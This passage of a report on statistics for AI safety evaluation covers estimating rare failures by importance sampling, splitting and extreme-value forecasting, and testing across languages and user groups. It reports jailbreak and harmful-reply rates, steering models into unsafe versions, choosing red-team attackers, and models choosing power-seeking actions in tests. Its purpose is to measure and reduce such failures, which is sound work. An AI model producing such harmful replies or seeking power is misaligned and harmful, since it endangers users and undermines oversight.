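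One common safeguard is to draw some of the tests, say a tenth, from real use. No weight can then exceed 10, so a surprise failure can't produce an estimate above 100%. But in 1,000 tests, the 100 conversations drawn from real use would have only a one in 10,000 chance of containing the second fault. Building a proposal for each fault and mixing them works better. With half the tests aimed at each fault, 900 tests would again measure the total rate to within 10%. Owen mentions an analysis of an electrical grid that covered about 5,000 ways of failing. Mixing proposals only works for known faults, so the evaluator should search for new kinds of failure before measuring how common they are.

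### What driving tests achieved

Developers of driverless cars faced this problem earlier. According to Fortune (2016), about 32,000 people died on American roads in 2013, or one for every 94 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive about 280 million miles without a death to show that it was no more dangerous than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded in *Driving to safety* that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, which the fleets of the day would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

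Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used importance sampling to shorten testing. They trained the simulated cars around the test vehicle to drive normally most of the time and make a dangerous manoeuvre at selected moments. On a simulated two-lane highway, this raised the crash rate from 0.16 to 3,200 per million tests. They then weighted each crash by how likely the other cars' manoeuvres were in ordinary traffic. The weighted rates matched those from ordinary simulations to within the experiment's precision, including for separate types of crash. Reaching the same precision took about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million. Across all their experiments, testing was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

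A badly trained proposal gave misleading results here too. Under one training method the crash rate kept rising, which looked like progress, but the resulting tests underestimated the true rate. Feng and colleagues could detect the error because they had also run 234 million ordinary simulations, but chatbot evaluators seldom have a comparable set of results to check against.

The weights are also harder to calculate for a chatbot. Records of ordinary traffic show how often drivers brake or change lanes, but nobody knows the probability that a user will type a particular message. A developer can avoid this problem by sampling from logged conversations, as Williams and colleagues suggest for deployment simulation, because the developer then sets the selection probabilities.

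For example, suppose a model fails in one in a million conversations, and a classifier that takes little compute flags 0.1% of past conversations, which contain 90% of the failures. The model then fails in about one flagged conversation in 1,100, and 111,000 replays would measure that rate to within 10%. Random sampling would need 900 times as many. The unflagged conversations are harder to measure because even if another 111,000 replays of these showed no failures, the upper bound on their failure rate would be 27 per million, far above the rate the developer is trying to measure.

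### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simplified version of the problem in which they could check the answers. They gave three tiny language models random strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next one. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then gave each estimation method a budget of only 65,536 model calls.

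The importance sampling methods search for inputs that produce the target, using the model's gradients, which show how changing each input token would affect the target's score. Another method, a form of activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find such an input. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

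Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation. But Wu and Hilton think extrapolation deserves more work because a search for failures can be hopeless even when their probability is easy to estimate. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, but the codes behave like random numbers, so the probability of any one of them is easy to calculate.

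*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports less reliable results for importance sampling. On the same benchmark, the method often found no triggering input for the rarest targets and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu's own method did as well as or better than the others when overestimates and underestimates were equally bad, but Wu and Hilton's extrapolation did better when underestimates were much worse, because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a catastrophe is rare enough to accept might prefer that bias.

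Parulekar and Liu's method is a form of splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. An evaluator runs 1,000 tests, scores how close each came to failure, and keeps the top 100. The evaluator then makes variations on those until there are 1,000 tests again, all at least as close to failure as the worst of the 100, and repeats the process. Reaching a one-in-a-million failure takes six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. If the variations were as good as fresh samples, 6,000 tests would estimate the failure rate with a relative error of about 23%, which plain sampling would need about 18 million tests to match. The method requires a score that rises gradually as failure approaches, because pass/fail results don't show which passing tests came closest to failing.

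In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied splitting to models they could only query from outside, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They estimated how often a prompt makes a model produce extremely long replies, in some cases with as few as 200 tests. A formula generated the prompts by turning random numbers into strings of tokens. This gives every prompt a known probability and lets evaluators compare models on equal terms, but the prompts are not drawn from what people write. Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as deployment rates, and their estimates changed substantially when they used a different source of prompts.

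### Rare replies to a single request

Because a model's replies vary, it can also fail only rarely on the same request. The elicitation probability of a request is the chance that the model's reply shows a given behaviour. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several small open models. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply. When it answered each 10,000 times, 74% got at least one. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

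An automatic grader judged the replies. A grader with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests even if the model never did anything wrong. The Olmo result suggests that this grader's false-alarm rate was no higher than about one in 50,000. If that rate was similar for both models, false alarms can't explain most of the increase for Llama.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to generate fewer replies. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sampled replies from that version, and weighted each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it. These weights are easy to calculate because a language model assigns a probability to every reply. The estimates agreed with those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to measure probabilities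 of around one in 10,000.

They also found that small changes in wording matter a lot. They had another model rephrase each request in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to trick the target. For one request, a rephrasing raised the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful reply from five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. No practical number of samples could confirm the lower figure, which might be too low if the unsafe version rarely writes some kinds of harmful reply. Even so, the result is another reason to test new wordings instead of repeating the same ones.

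The method needs access to the model's weights, which most outside auditors lack, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids building an unsafe model by sampling only from the original one. It periodically shifts the budget towards partly written replies that seem, from the model's internal activations, to be heading for a failure, so it also requires access to the model's internals.

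Importance sampling and splitting both work by causing failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that this may be dangerous if the failures are severe. For example, an evaluator might not want an agent to carry out 90 real cyberattacks to get a precise estimate. Forecasting can instead use tests in which nothing goes wrong to estimate the risk.

### Forecasting from near misses

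*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses a small set of test queries to estimate the highest elicitation probability of any query in a much larger deployment.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query. The cheapest way is to calculate the probability that the model would write one specific bad reply.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities.
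3. Take the ten highest scores. Fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that reach it.
4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score there back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line straight. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of the worst query's elicitation probability shrinks by the same factor. In this invented example, it halves each time.

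| How rare the query is | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | forecast |
| 1 in a million | 32% | forecast |

A developer that ran 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no failure, but the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries would fail about one time in ten.

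The same line also forecasts the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the aggregate risk. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every query once. It can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

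### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write large numbers of requests for dangerous information. They made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and checked the forecasts against sets of at least 10,000. They also tested whether different instructions from a developer would lead a model to choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. They compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table converts their average errors into factors, so 10 means a forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

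| Forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: probability for the worst query | 50 | 250 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold (from 1,000 queries) | 6 | 11,000 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk (from 1,000 queries) | 20 | 320 |
| Misaligned actions: probability for the worst query | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned actions: share of queries above a threshold | 11 | 13,000 |

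The log-normal baseline estimates shares so poorly because a modest error in the shape of the tail causes a very large error in the estimated number of queries above a high threshold. It also made the more dangerous kind of error more often, underestimating the worst query's misuse risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

The large typical error, a factor of 50, comes mostly from measuring the probability of one exact sentence, which can be minute. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of dangerous information. The typical error for the worst query was about a factor of 1.5. This measure is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it requires many replies per query. Anyone with access to the weights could use Angell and colleagues' importance sampling to reduce the compute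 needed.

### A cheap attacker or an expensive one

The forecasts can also help a red team decide which model should write its attacks. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, the red team chose between Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find the single query with the highest elicitation probability. They assumed that a Sonnet query cost between 10 and 100 times as much as a Haiku query. At 10 times the price, for example, a budget that buys 50,000 Haiku queries buys 5,000 Sonnet queries. The red team would first try 100 to 1,000 queries from each model, fit a line to each set, and compare the forecast for 50,000 Haiku queries with the forecast for 5,000 Sonnet queries.

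In one case, Sonnet wrote better attacks and improved faster with more queries, but the forecast correctly favoured Haiku because the red team could afford ten times as many Haiku queries. Over 223 combinations of budget, price and trial size, the forecast picked the better attacker 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

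The improvement from 54% to 63% is small, and the budgets exclude the cost of the trial. If Sonnet costs 20 times as much as Haiku, a trial of 500 Sonnet queries costs as much as 10,000 Haiku queries, which was the entire smallest budget. The forecast is therefore most useful when a short trial can guide a large campaign or several later ones. The experiment was also scored only on the most effective query, so a red team that wants to find many different failures might do better to use both attackers.

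### When the tail is not yet visible

The forecast assumes the test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from one pool. For some risks, past conversations may be a reasonable substitute for deployment queries, but checking that they look similar to current conversations isn't enough. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ enormously in their worst cases.

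Attackers deliberately break the assumption that users write their queries independently. Suppose about one query in 100,000 has a 10% chance of eliciting a failure. If one person discovers such a query and 1,000 others copy it, the model will fail about 100 times. The original forecast would have been correct for independent users, but it doesn't account for people reusing queries that work. For misuse, a forecast is better evidence about how soon somebody will find a weakness than about how much harm will follow.

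A forecast can also fail if the tests contain no example of the most dangerous kind of query. Suppose one query in 20,000 belongs to a separate kind with an elicitation probability of 50%. A test set of 1,000 would miss that kind 95% of the time, and the line would then describe only the other queries. For a deployment of 100,000 queries, the developer would expect about 0.6 failures and get about three. Importance sampling fails in the same way when its proposal misses a fault, and in both cases the results would not reveal the error.

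Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecast is also inaccurate on real prompts. They used WildChat messages marked as toxic to estimate the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven open models they tested, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast was too low for the worst prompt. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of 2,050. An offensive first word is a crude measure of harm, but the result is worrying because the extrapolation was so short.

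Angell and colleagues got better results when they forecast the worst case among rephrased harmful requests, but their test was easier. The deployment set was only a little over twice the size of the evaluation set, and they split the rephrasings at random, so versions of the same request would usually appear in both. Jones and colleagues extrapolated further, by up to a factor of 1,000, but extrapolating from a test set of a few thousand queries to a service with billions would mean going well beyond that.

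Random error adds to these problems, because the line depends on only ten queries no matter how many the developer tested. Schwarzer and Niekum show that this noise tends to make forecasts too high, while a missing kind of query makes them too low. These errors can partly cancel, so one accurate forecast doesn't prove that the method suits a model.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst cases become easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of about three, so the typical error on a logarithmic scale fell by somewhat less than half. But training a model to do well on a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk, so they recommend checking the result with measurements not used in the training.

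A developer can check the straight line without scoring more queries by holding out some of the data. With 10,000 scored queries, it can use random sets of 1,000 to forecast the worst score among the other 9,000, then compare each forecast with the actual worst score. If the forecasts are usually too low, the developer shouldn't extend the line to a million queries. If they are accurate, the line is probably sound for the kinds of query in the collection. This check would also miss any kind of query too rare to appear among the 10,000, so the developer should still spend part of its budget on red teaming that looks for new kinds of failure.

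## Testing across languages and user groups

A failure that is rare among all users can be common within a small group of them. In the running example, the failure rate among people in acute distress could double without changing the overall rate by more than the margin of error. A model could fail speakers of a less common language just as often without noticeably changing the average.

A proportional split also gives a small group too few tests to measure its own failure rate precisely. For a group with share of use w and failure rate p, the margin of error from a total of N tests is roughly

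1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/(wN))

A group with 1% of use therefore has a margin ten times as wide as the whole sample's, if both fail equally often.

### Equal numbers, equal precision or worst first

The simplest alternative is to give every group the same number of tests. Another is to give every group the same margin of error, which means testing in proportion to p(1 − p). Neither rule depends on a group's share of use. *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers* (Ji, Logan and colleagues, 2020) derives a compromise that minimizes squared error when each group's error is weighted by its share of use. The table applies the rules to 10,000 tests divided among three invented groups, with margins of error in percentage points.

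| Rule | Tests per group | 90% of use, fails 0.5% | 9% of use, fails 1% | 1% of use, fails 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | wN | 9,000 (±0.15) | 900 (±0.65) | 100 (±4.3) |
| Compromise | in proportion to √(wp(1 − p)) | 5,644 (±0.18) | 2,518 (±0.39) | 1,838 (±1.0) |
| Equal numbers | N ÷ number of groups | 3,333 (±0.24) | 3,333 (±0.34) | 3,333 (±0.74) |
| Equal precision | in proportion to p(1 − p) | 798 (±0.49) | 1,587 (±0.49) | 7,615 (±0.49) |

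Making the estimate for the smallest group more precise makes the overall estimate less precise. The overall failure rate is 0.59%, and the margin of error on that estimate grows from 0.15 points under the proportional split to 0.22 with equal numbers and 0.44 with equal precision. Equal precision also requires a guess at the failure rates, and the resulting margin of 0.49 points for each group is nearly useless for a group that fails 0.5% of the time. Equal numbers are a sensible default for a developer that knows little about its groups.

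A developer that mainly wants to find the group the model serves worst can let the results decide. One rule calculates a 95% upper bound on each group's failure rate and runs the next test in the group with the highest bound:

next group = the g with the largest U(f_g, n_g)

Here f_g is the number of failures in n_g tests, and the bound U is about 3/n_g when there are no failures. A group gets more tests if its tests fail often or if it has had few of them. In the example, the two larger groups would typically get around 100 tests each before their bounds fell below the smallest group's. The smallest group would get nearly all the remaining tests. The developer would learn the smallest group's failure rate to within 0.4 percentage points, but only that the other two groups' rates were probably below about 5%.

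*Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (Shekhar, Fields and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar rule to choose training data, and adds a safeguard that works like a minimum allocation for each group, growing with the budget. After t samples, any group with fewer than t^ξ samples gets priority, where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer sets. With ξ at 0.5, every group would have at least about 100 of the first 10,000 samples.

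Ji and colleagues use Thompson sampling instead, drawing a plausible accuracy for each group and testing the group with the lowest draw. To find which of 1,000 image categories a classifier got wrong most often, they needed labels for 9.3% of the test images, compared with 97% when they chose images at random. The reduction was small on a data set with 10 categories, and on one with 14, Thompson sampling needed slightly more labels than random choice.

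The group with the most failures in testing may rank worst only by chance. Suppose a model fails 2% of the time in all of 50 languages and the developer runs 100 tests in each. There is a 54% chance that at least one language will show six or more failures, three times the expected number. The developer should therefore run fresh tests in the worst-looking language before reporting its failure rate or trying to fix the model.

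### Assurance in fifty languages

Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% in one language takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, so showing it for each of 50 languages takes about 150,000 tests, which is 15 times the budget in the running example. Even then, if all 50 failure rates were just above 0.1%, each language would have a 5% chance of passing, and the developer would have a 92% chance of wrongly approving at least one.

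To be 95% sure of all 50 at once, the developer can divide the permitted 5% chance of error by 50, a method called the Bonferroni correction. With G groups, the number of failure-free tests that each one needs becomes

n ≈ ln(G/0.05) ÷ limit

Testing 50 languages against a limit of 0.1% takes about 6,900 tests per language, or 345,000 in all. The number per language rises slowly as languages are added, reaching 9,200 for 500 languages.

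The developer doesn't need this correction if it will release the model only when every language passes. A language with an unacceptable failure rate has at most a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 of its tests, and a single failure in any language blocks the release. But this rule would also block good models. If the true failure rate were 0.01% in every language, a tenth of the limit, about 13 of the 50 languages would show at least one failure. To approve such a model, the developer would have to allow each language a few failures and run more tests to compensate.

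Splitting 10,000 tests evenly across 50 languages gives each language 200. If none of the tests fails, the upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is 1.5% for any one language. A bound that holds for all 50 languages at once is 3.4% for each.

Evaluators who compare many groups or models need the same correction. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, tested whether setting a harmful request in South Korea instead of the United States changed the effect of asking in Korean. The change was significant for three of 14 models when each was considered separately, but for only two after a Bonferroni correction.

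### Borrowing information between groups

Evaluators can get more from small samples by assuming that the groups resemble one another to some extent. *SureMap* (2024) compares the two extremes, which are giving every group the overall average and estimating each group separately. It explains that the overall average is biased unless all the groups are equal, but varies much less from sample to sample.

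Partial pooling lies between the two. If the average failure rate across groups is m, a simple version estimates a group's rate as

(f + K × m)/(n + K)

The average counts as K extra tests. The developer sets K from how much the groups' results differ beyond chance, and K is larger when the groups are more alike. In this invented example, m is 2% and K is 100.

| Language | Tests | Failures | Separate estimate | Partially pooled estimate |
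|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 20 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| B | 50 | 0 | 0% | 1.3% |
| C | 50 | 5 | 10% | 4.7% |
| C, after more tests | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 9.3% |

Language A has enough tests of its own that pooling hardly matters. For language B, 1.3% is a more believable estimate than zero. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) found that three methods of this kind gave substantially more accurate estimates than estimating each group separately. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) found that one of the three, empirical Bayes, also gave narrower confidence intervals than separate estimates did.

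Pooling changes estimates most for the small groups whose problems a developer most needs to see. If language C's true failure rate is 10%, pooling has cut the estimate by more than half, and C would pass a limit of 5%. An average of 2% with a K of 100 amounts to assuming that only about one language in 2,800 fails more than 10% of the time, so the method treats most of C's failures as bad luck.

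Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, reduce this problem with a form of pooling that shrinks small differences strongly towards zero but keeps large ones when the data support them. Five failures in 50 tests may still be too few to provide strong support, so language C needs more tests. Pooled estimates are useful for describing many groups at once and for choosing where to test next. To show that every group is acceptable, the developer should rely on each group's own results.

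### Safety in different languages

Early tests found large gaps between languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which translating unsafe requests into low-resource languages (those with little training text) raised the share that got past a model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%.

Much of that gap has closed in the leading models. Lee and colleagues tested 13 models on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages. On average, 24.5% of replies in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese were unsafe, compared with 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. The gap varied widely by model.

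| Model | Extra unsafe replies in low-resource languages (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.4 |

Some models are less safe in English than in other languages. Zhang and colleagues collected 1.9 million replies to the same requests in different languages from 61 configurations, each a model with particular sampling settings. Of these, 22 failed most often in English, including every version of Grok and DeepSeek. Grok's configurations gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Misunderstood requests explained little of this difference, since correcting for them changed Grok's rates by less than one percentage point.

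Models may be much less safe in languages with less training data than those in MultiJail. *LSR* (2026), which tested West African languages, warns that a model known to be about 90% safe in English may comply with around half of harmful requests in those languages.

Government institutes from Singapore, Kenya, Japan and elsewhere have run joint tests in which people who know each language checked the results. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The share of acceptable replies in other languages was within about 10% to 15% of the English figure. Results were weakest for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), where only about half of replies in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable for at least one model.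 But on privacy, English scored 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

A later joint exercise tested agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, found no consistent pattern by language. Only one of the two models did better in English. With 156 tasks for each model and language, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the exercise could have detected only large differences.

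Differences between languages can also come from the grader. In the first exercise, the grading model disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese replies and 15.0% of Telugu ones. It often accepted replies that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. For agents, the two graders disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the language. A developer therefore has to pay for some human grading in every language it wants to compare.

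### Whether the differences should change the split

The average gap Lee and colleagues found is too small to matter for allocation. Under Neyman allocation, a language with a failure rate of 24.5% would get less than 4% more tests than one with a rate of 22.2% and the same number of conversations. A fixed rule that doubled the tests in low-resource languages would put the extra tests in the wrong languages for models such as Grok.

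A single model's failure rate can vary enough between languages to affect how tests should be allocated. If a model fails 10% of the time in one language and 2% in another, Neyman allocation gives the first about twice as many tests per conversation, and a search for failures should favour it even more. The developer has to measure these gaps for its own model. A pilot with 100 tests in each of 50 languages takes 5,000 tests. If the developer then looks more closely at every language with six or more failures, it will catch 94% of the languages with a 10% failure rate and wrongly flag under 2% of those with a 2% failure rate.

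A smaller pilot may show that a problem exists without showing where. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) gave 75 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B in each of six languages. None of the English replies was unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The combined difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the unsafe rate for one kind of request in Yoruba was 24%, with an interval from 11.5% to 43.4%, and no Yoruba speaker had checked the six replies counted as unsafe.

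Gaikwad also dropped requests for copyrighted lyrics, because the model could reproduce them in English but couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics. A low failure rate can reflect a model's lack of ability in a language, and it may rise when the next model is more fluent.

### Children and speakers of dialects

Jiao and colleagues' incident collection shows that AI has harmed children, but it can't show how often models fail them. Benchmarks come closer to measuring this. In *CAREBench*, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models 500 risky prompts and found failure rates from 2% to 58%. Only four of the twelve risk categories concern a child using the model. The other eight concern people who want to use it against a child, so the overall rate doesn't measure how often models fail young users.

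*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested 13 models on questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. A grader scored the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safety, simple language and emotional support. When nothing showed that the user was a child, the models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31. Hints in the question raised scores by 0.89 points on average, and telling the model the child's age raised them by 1.67. The test itself creates part of this gap, because a reply that would suit an adult gets a low score even when the model could not have known that a child was asking. The gap is still large enough to justify testing with and without age information as separate contexts.

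Recent evidence on dialects is scarce. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which models gave speakers of African-American English less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgements than speakers of Standard American English. This finding is a good reason to include dialects in a pilot, but it doesn't show how many tests they should get afterwards.

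### Users a developer cannot identify

The language of a conversation is usually obvious, but a user's age, disability or ethnicity often isn't. A developer could train a classifier to guess, but its errors would distort the results. Suppose children write 2% of conversations, and a classifier flags 80% of these and 5% of the others. Only about a quarter of the flagged conversations would come from children. If the model failed children 10% of the time and everyone else 1%, the failure rate in the flagged conversations would be 3.2%, less than a third of the true rate for children.

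Guessing traits such as race or gender can also put members of already marginalised groups at risk, as *A structured regression approach* warns. A safer way is to ask volunteers to state their group and share their conversations, although volunteers may differ from other users. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes a method from survey research that can correct for some of these differences. The method estimates each subgroup's rate with partial pooling, then weights the subgroups to match the whole population.

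Simulated users are another substitute. An evaluator instructs a second model to play, for example, a nine-year-old who keeps asking follow-up questions. This avoids exposing real children to harmful replies, and the evaluator can change the child's age and nothing else. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) used simulated children and found an average safety score of 0.715 for ages 6 to 8 and 0.797 for ages 9 to 11. In Arif and colleagues' simulated conversations, the quality of replies fell by up to 0.96 points as the child asked more questions.

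Models that simulate children may leave out misspellings, misunderstandings and secrets that are rare in their training data. For *CAREBench*, a clinical psychologist reviewed prompts written by models and rated 73% of them very realistic, and the team revised the ones the psychologist flagged. Such a review can remove implausible prompts but can't supply the ones that nobody thought of. Simulated conversations are therefore better for finding failures than for estimating how often real children encounter them.

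### Recruiting testers from the groups concerned

Members of a group can recognise harms missing from the developer's list. Gaikwad argues that an automated attacker searches a given list of harms faster than people do but cannot detect that the list is incomplete. Translating one set of English prompts into 50 languages repeats any omission 50 times. He compares this to pulse oximeters, which manufacturers calibrated mostly on light-skinned people. The devices missed dangerously low blood oxygen in Black patients nearly three times as often as in white patients, and hospitals used them for decades before the problem became widely known.

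Developers often bring such testers in late or not at all. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming data and concluded that these practitioners tend to think about risk without considering who the user is or the context of use. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) criticises the first joint language exercise on similar grounds. Kenya's institute graded and analysed the Kiswahili replies, but it did not choose the models or define the measures. In the later exercise on agents, Kenya also contributed ten fraud tasks.

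Some companies are recruiting more widely. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes a Microsoft programme that works with universities and regional experts.

Recruited testers cannot replace a random sample. A dozen Kiswahili-speaking professionals may have little in common with the teenagers who use the model in Kiswahili. Members of the same group also disagree. When a second parent regraded 30 *CAREBench* prompts, the two parents agreed on 78%. A developer with few expert hours should spend them on work that automation does badly, such as adding harms to the list, rewriting prompts for local circumstances and checking the grader. It should then use automated tests to measure how often the new failures occur.

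## Deciding when to stop testing and what to leave to monitoring

A developer that has found many failures still has to decide whether to keep testing. The number of failures that have turned up only once is a more useful guide than the total, because a list of fifteen could be nearly complete or barely begun.

### Faults seen only once

Marcel Böhme, a software researcher, took this idea from ecologists, who use it to estimate how much of a forest's wildlife they have not yet seen. In *STADS* he applied it to fuzzing, the automated testing of software with huge numbers of generated inputs. If f₁ kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in n tests, the Good–Turing estimate is

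chance that the next test shows a new kind ≈ f₁/n

We can see why by setting aside one of the n tests at random. It shows a kind missing from all the others only if that kind appeared exactly once, which has probability f₁/n. The next test is compared with n earlier tests instead of n − 1, so its chance of showing a new kind is about the same.

Suppose a random sample of 10,000 conversations in the running example contains 44 failures. Reviewers trace 28 of them to three common faults. Four more faults appear twice each, and another eight appear once each. The chance that the next conversation shows a new kind of failure is then about 8/10,000, or 0.08%.

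This is also the combined failure rate of all undiscovered faults. If the developer repaired all fifteen known faults perfectly, the overall failure rate would fall from 0.44% to about 0.08%. On a service with 100 million conversations a week, about 80,000 would still go wrong each week. The estimate is rough because it is based on eight faults. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.16%.

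Böhme's example was a fuzzer that ran for a week on an image-decoding library. He counted each different path that inputs took through the library's code as a separate kind.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tested | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 8 in 10 million |
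| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

Someone who looked only at the last row would think the search was closer to finished after 12 hours than after 24.

The fuzzer never crashed the library. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes a crash, because a crash would have counted as a new kind. But if the 63.6 million inputs had been a simple random sample, the 3/n rule would have given a much lower bound, about 5 in 100 million. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore most useful when some failures have appeared and the evaluator wants to know whether other kinds remain.

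The estimate assumes that every test is an independent draw from the same source, and it applies only to that source. Böhme's figures cover only the inputs his fuzzer could generate. Similarly, an estimate from red-team prompts predicts what the next red-team prompt will reveal, which may be a poor guide to the next real conversation.

Adaptive testing breaks the assumption, which is dangerous because the search then looks nearly complete when it may not be. When a rule returns to scenarios that have failed, each fault soon appears a second time, so few faults stay in the "seen once" group. Writing many prompts from one template has a similar effect. Böhme's fuzzer was adaptive too, and his estimates generally improved as testing went on. But a related forecast made ten minutes into the run predicted 71.7% code coverage five minutes later, and coverage jumped to 83.3%.

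The estimate also depends on how reviewers sort the failures. If they label everything "bad advice", no kind of failure will appear only once, and the estimate will be zero. A grader's false alarms raise the estimate, since each one can look like a new kind of failure. People should therefore check the failures that appear only once, which is practical because there are usually few of them.

An evaluator can calculate the estimate separately for each context and use it to run each test where it is worth most. In the earlier example with 500 tests each in health and acute distress, about six health faults and three distress faults would have appeared exactly once. The estimates are therefore 1.2% for health and 0.6% for distress, which correctly favours health without the developer having to guess how many faults exist. In 2018, Google's fuzzing service gave more than 50 software projects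 roughly equal time, which Böhme called a waste because some stopped making progress within hours.

### Checking results along the way

If evaluators check results as they arrive and stop once the results are good enough, ordinary statistics will make the model look safer than it is. Each check is another chance to see a good result by luck, and stopping then makes that result final.

Suppose a model fails in 1% of conversations and the developer wants to show that the rate is lower. By the usual standard, 299 tests without a failure would be enough, and this model would pass all 299 only 5% of the time. But if the developer makes a small repair that has no effect after each failure and restarts the count, the model will reach 299 passes in a row after about 1,900 tests on average. With a budget of 10,000 tests, the developer has a 99% chance of approving a model that never improved.

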